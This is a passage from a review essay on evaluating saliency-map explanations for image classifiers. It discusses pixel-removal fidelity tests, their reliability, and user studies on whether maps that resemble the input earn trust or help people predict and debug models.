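Multiplying the gradient by the input improved the score on both networks. Cai and colleagues take this as an improvement in the explanation, but the test may favour multiplication. They replace removed pixels with the baseline value that integrated gradients uses. A pixel that already has this value gets an importance of 0, and removing it changes nothing. Ranking pixels by their distance from the baseline would keep those whose replacement changes the image most, without using the network at all. The comparison includes a random ranking but not an edge filter or the raw image, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from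 the network.

Cai and colleagues also judge their tests partly by whether integrated gradients outperforms SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as they expect on theoretical grounds. This is somewhat circular, because the tests are supposed to show which method is best. But the tests can contradict that expectation, since integrated gradients barely did better than random on the Swin Transformer.

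### How reliable removal scores are

Tomsett and colleagues examined removal tests without retraining. They wanted scores for individual maps, whereas ROAR scores only whole methods. They trained a convolutional network without biases on CIFAR-10 and compared four saliency methods against a Sobel filter on all 10,000 test images. The methods were the gradient map, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and a version of SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output.

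They removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. If a map is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The two orders gave nearly opposite rankings of the methods. With the least important pixels removed first, the Sobel filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. With the most important removed first, gradient × input did best when the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best when they were replaced with a random colour.

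The Sobel filter did well when the pixels it ranked as least important were removed first. It gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, such as a blue sky, and replacing pixels there with the average colour removes little that helps to recognise the object. The filter did badly when Tomsett and colleagues removed the edges first, because the average colour only changed the contrast along each edge and left the edge visible. Neither reason has to do with what the network had learned.

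They also tested a measure called *faithfulness*, the Pearson correlation between each pixel's importance and the drop in confidence after removing that pixel alone. Its average was close to zero for every method and lowest for the Sobel filter. It correlated only weakly (0.34 at most) with the AOPC for the most important pixels, and slightly negatively with the AOPC for the least important ones. These measures are all meant to capture fidelity, but they evidently measure different things.

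The rankings also changed from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the rankings from different images agree. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of the methods, and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the Sobel filter, which had the most predictable rank. Even a clear difference between two methods' average scores is therefore a poor guide to which of their maps describes a given prediction better. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and dataset, and present their results as a warning rather than a general law.

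Another approach is to ask whether a method distinguishes between classes at all. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, write the maps for all classes as the columns of a matrix, after rescaling each map to add up to 1. From the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, they compute

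$$\text{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}{\sigma_1}$$

An edge filter or a copy of the input gives the same map for every class, so only $\sigma_1$ is nonzero and the score is 1, the lowest possible. But a high score doesn't prove fidelity, because a program that assigned a different arbitrary pixel to each of ten classes would get $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, the highest possible score for ten classes. Maeß and colleagues found in their experiments that removing pixels only partly captures the balance between stable maps and maps that distinguish between classes.

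### Correlating similarity with fidelity

The most direct test of the claim would be to compute input-map similarity and fidelity for many maps and correlate the two. Clark and colleagues and Tomsett and colleagues included maps that resemble the input, but neither group calculated this correlation. In Tomsett and colleagues' rankings, the Sobel filter's map was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first, but the worst by faithfulness. Similarity to the edges of an image could therefore correlate positively with one measure of fidelity and negatively with the other.

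Retraining tests give some evidence that maps more similar to the input are worse explanations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR, a retraining test, to CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a form of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose coarse heat maps look much less like the photograph, did far better.

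But the smoothness of the maps also affected the result. When the researchers blurred the maps of another method, InputIBA, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. Blurring adds no information about the network. It probably helps because removing the pixels that a smooth map highlights takes out whole regions, while a detailed map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can guess the missing ones. A study that correlated similarity with ROAR scores would have to compare maps of equal smoothness. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the effect of blurring for an effect of fidelity.

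## What people conclude from maps that look like the input

A saliency map that resembles its input might be more useful to the people who look at it, even if the resemblance is no evidence of fidelity. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed "being visually pleasing" as a requirement for explanations, on the grounds that it should increase users' trust in the system, but left user studies to future work.

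User studies by other researchers have measured different things. Some had people rate how good a map was, some had them report whether they trusted the model, and some tested whether they judged the model correctly. Someone can like a map and trust the model but still be wrong about how the model works.

None of the main studies measured how similar the maps were to their inputs, so most of them offer only indirect evidence about the claim. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in which some participants saw a map made from the picture alone, without using the classifier.

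### Which maps people rate highly

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared people's ratings of saliency maps with two kinds of mask that mark the object in a photograph. The first kind covered the object's exact shape and gave every pixel equal weight. For the second, ten people per image outlined the areas that best represented the object, and areas that more people chose got more weight. In pictures of animals, people tended to choose the face.

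They computed Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each map $E$ by its average difference from a mask $M$, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |E_i - M_i|$$

Then 200 online participants rated "how good" the AI's explanation was on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores from the hand-drawn areas and at 0.27 with those from the exact shape. The two scores account for only about 18 and 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings (the squares of the correlations). People liked maps somewhat better if they matched the object, especially the parts that people themselves look at.

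The ratings also showed some biases. Participants penalised maps more for missing part of the object than for including background. They rated the blocky maps from LIME, which scores whole patches of an image, lower than the smooth maps from Grad-CAM, and the scores against the masks didn't account for the difference. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several scored below 0.3 against both masks. Most of these maps marked only one animal in a picture of several. The participants weren't necessarily wrong about them, since a network may need only one of the dogs in a picture to recognise a dog.

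Mohseni and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring maps against a mask and asking people to rate them. Mask-based scores are repeatable but miss some of what people want from an explanation. Ratings capture more of this but include people's biases, and researchers have to collect them again for every new method.

Neither measures fidelity, which the study assumed. An accurate map of a classifier that relies on the background, like the gazelle classifier, would probably score badly on both.

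### Whether clearer maps earn more trust

Bhusal and colleagues asked about trust directly in their 2026 study of adversarial training with a smoothing step. They first measured how sparse and how stable the maps were. For sparsity they used the Gini index, which sorts the absolute importances from the smallest, $E_{(1)}$, to the largest, $E_{(N)}$:

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{E_{(k)}}{\sum_j E_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

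A map of four equal values has an index of 0, and a map with a single nonzero pixel out of four has an index of 0.75. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index of gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, and the index was still 0.67 with smoothing.

They measured stability in two ways. One was the SSIM between the maps for an image and for a noisy copy, which improved with adversarial training and again with smoothing. The other, relative output stability, searches for a small change to the image that alters the map a lot and the class scores $S$ very little, while the predicted class stays the same:

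$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|}{\max\big( \|S(x) - S(x')\|,\, \epsilon \big)}$$

Lower values are better, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adversarial training raised the values. For gradient maps on Fashion MNIST, the value was 11.03 with ordinary training, 13.12 with adversarial training and 11.77 with smoothing, so smoothing reversed about two-thirds of the increase. On CIFAR-10, smoothing reversed almost none of the increase (2.33, 2.55 and 2.54, in the same order).

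The 65 participants in the user study were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw gradient maps from all three networks for 20 images, 10 from each of these datasets, without knowing which network a map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the model's classification based on it. At the end they chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

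| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

Trust rose by more than a point while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten percentage points. The extra trust may have been partly deserved, because the adversarially trained networks did far better on attacked images. But participants saw only maps, which didn't show either kind of accuracy. Fidelity can't explain much of the increase in trust either. In a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels, switching from ordinary training to adversarial training with smoothing raised the score for gradient maps only from 0.22 to 0.23 on Fashion MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10.

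None of the study's questions had a right answer, so it measured perceived sufficiency and trust rather than correct judgement. It varied how clear the maps looked by changing the networks. One participant praised a map from the smoothed network because it "better matches the object", so resemblance to the object was at least one reason for preferring these maps.

Earlier user studies had found less of an effect. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) summarized them as showing that saliency maps hardly affected people's understanding of a model and didn't affect their trust in it. The results needn't conflict, since participants may trust a clear map more than a speckled one without trusting the model more than they would with no map.

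More trust isn't always an improvement. Mohseni and colleagues cite one study in which deceptive explanations led people to accept wrong predictions, and another in which misleading explanations made experts in law and criminal justice more trusting.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Researchers can test whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In a learning phase, participants saw images, each with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images without maps. A map shown with a new image might have given away the answer without teaching participants how the classifier works.

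A method's utility is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that never saw any maps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after learning with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after learning without maps})}$$

A value above 1 means the maps helped. In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves in a way that non-experts find hard to work out. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. A control group saw maps of the parts of a picture that stand out, computed without the classifier.

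| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image and records the effect) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
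| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped participants predict the classifier's outputs for huskies and wolves, but the control map did not. By the last of three sessions, participants who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who had seen no maps. Participants needed to learn that the classifier relied on the background, so a map that clearly outlined the husky would have pointed them towards the wrong rule.

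Comparing the gradient map with gradient × input comes closest to varying resemblance while keeping the classifier fixed. Multiplying by the input usually makes a map look more like the picture, but it didn't make the map more useful in any of the three tasks. This isn't a clean test, because the two maps also measure slightly different things about the classifier. Integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, did better than the plain gradient in the task with huskies and wolves and slightly worse in the other two.

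None of the maps helped with the ImageNet photographs. Colin and colleagues found that fidelity scores didn't predict when a method would help. Measures of a map's complexity, or of how hard it was to tell what feature it highlighted, predicted the failures better.

### Deciding whether a label is right

People may also use a map to decide whether to accept a prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants an image, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

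One of the heat maps came from PoolNet, a separate network trained to highlight the main object in any picture. It does not use the classifier whose decision the participants had to judge. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, also with wrong labels.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet, per cent correct | Dog breeds, per cent correct |
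|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| PoolNet's map of the main object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation (finds a small region that gives the class a high score) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The three kinds of heat map produced no statistically significant differences on ImageNet, even though one of them ignored the classifier. On the dog breeds, extremal perturbation maps and training images made people significantly worse at judging the labels. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs.

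Maps do better if we leave out the adversarial images and weight the others by how often they occur in ImageNet. The classifier alone, with a threshold on its confidence, was then right 80.8 per cent of the time, and people who saw only its confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time. All three groups shown heat maps, including the group shown PoolNet's, were right roughly 87 to 89 per cent of the time. A picture of where the object is may therefore help people check a label, even if it contains no information about the classifier. This gives some support to the claim that resemblance makes maps useful, but the maps help people understand the photograph rather than the model. People shown PoolNet's maps also rejected labels more often than the other groups did, which makes the comparison less certain.

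Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three automatic scores predicted how well people did with a map. All three scores compare the map with a box drawn around the object. The highest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For the other combinations of map and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. So how well a map marked the object hardly predicted whether it would help people. But the calculation used only correctly labelled images, so it can't show which maps help people catch mistakes.

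The study also excluded gradient maps, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot, because they were too noisy to be useful. This suggests a map has to be readable before it can help anyone, but it also means the main experiment compared only maps that looked clear enough to pass the pilot.

### Finding faulty models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was normal. The others had learned to rely on the background, been trained on wrong labels, had their top layer randomised, or been shown breeds they had not been trained on.

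Participants firmly rejected the last three models, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on the background was harder to judge. Its median rating was 2 with both gradient maps and SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for the normal model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3.

The maps did contain a warning sign, since Adebayo and colleagues had confirmed in separate tests that such maps give importance to the background if the model relies on it. Most participants noticed that these maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The researchers add that people may have relied on the labels because they already knew something about dogs, and might use maps more in an unfamiliar task. The experiment varied the models and the saliency methods, but did not vary the maps' resemblance to the input.

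In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 participants used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People may notice what a map highlights without learning the rule behind it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that maps led participants to mention the highlighted features and consider them important, but warns that this may not help them predict the network's output. For example, the network might respond to a picture's overall brightness or contrast, which a map of individual pixels can't show.

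### The case for readable maps

Someone who favors clear maps can accept all these results and still value readability. Colin and colleagues argue that an explanation has to be both faithful and understandable. If two maps are equally faithful, we should prefer the one that people can read.

High fidelity scores alone don't make maps useful, either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which discusses the same three tasks, reports that the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the highest fidelity scores. This supports treating readability and fidelity as separate qualities, although the mismatch may be partly because the scores are unreliable.

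The defence works only if someone has established by other means that the map is faithful to the model. This has to be done for the version people see, because displaying absolute values can hide information in the signed map.

*ConEx* (2026), which explains classifiers by highlighting concepts in an image, tests whether people understand the concepts separately from fidelity. Its user study with 58 participants tested whether people could match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and whether they could recognise and name the candidates. Other experiments measured fidelity, and a concept could fail them even if everyone could name it.

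### Seeing one's own reasons in a map

The main objection to relying on readable maps is confirmation bias, the tendency to treat anything that fits our expectations as evidence for them. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how we may accept a map that highlights the object because we would use the object ourselves, even if the network uses something else. If the network uses the object but the map highlights something else, we have no obvious way to tell that the map is wrong.

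A familiar outline makes the problem worse because it lets viewers supply their own explanation. A map that covers a whole husky could come from a network that uses the ears, the fur or the body shape. One viewer may conclude that the network used the ears and another that it used the fur, and both will think the map supports them. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, add that people can misread even an accurate map if they don't know which question it answers. Fur texture might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

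Researchers can have the same bias. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises papers that present examples that match human understanding as proof that their method is better. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), many studies still evaluate maps by visually comparing them with the objects in the image, often alongside numerical measures.

Looking at maps can still help with debugging, as *AttributionLab* concedes. If a map highlights bamboo when the label is a dog breed, a developer has reason to test the model on dogs without bamboo. The developer is then using their expectations to choose an experiment, not to decide whether the model relies on bamboo.

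User studies can also limit the bias by withholding the answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heat maps for photographs containing at least two objects and had to say which object each map explained. They didn't know the text prompt behind the map and learned the correct answer only afterwards, so they couldn't approve a map because it matched a label they had already read. But the correct answer was the object named in the prompt, and participants could identify it without learning which of its features the model had used.
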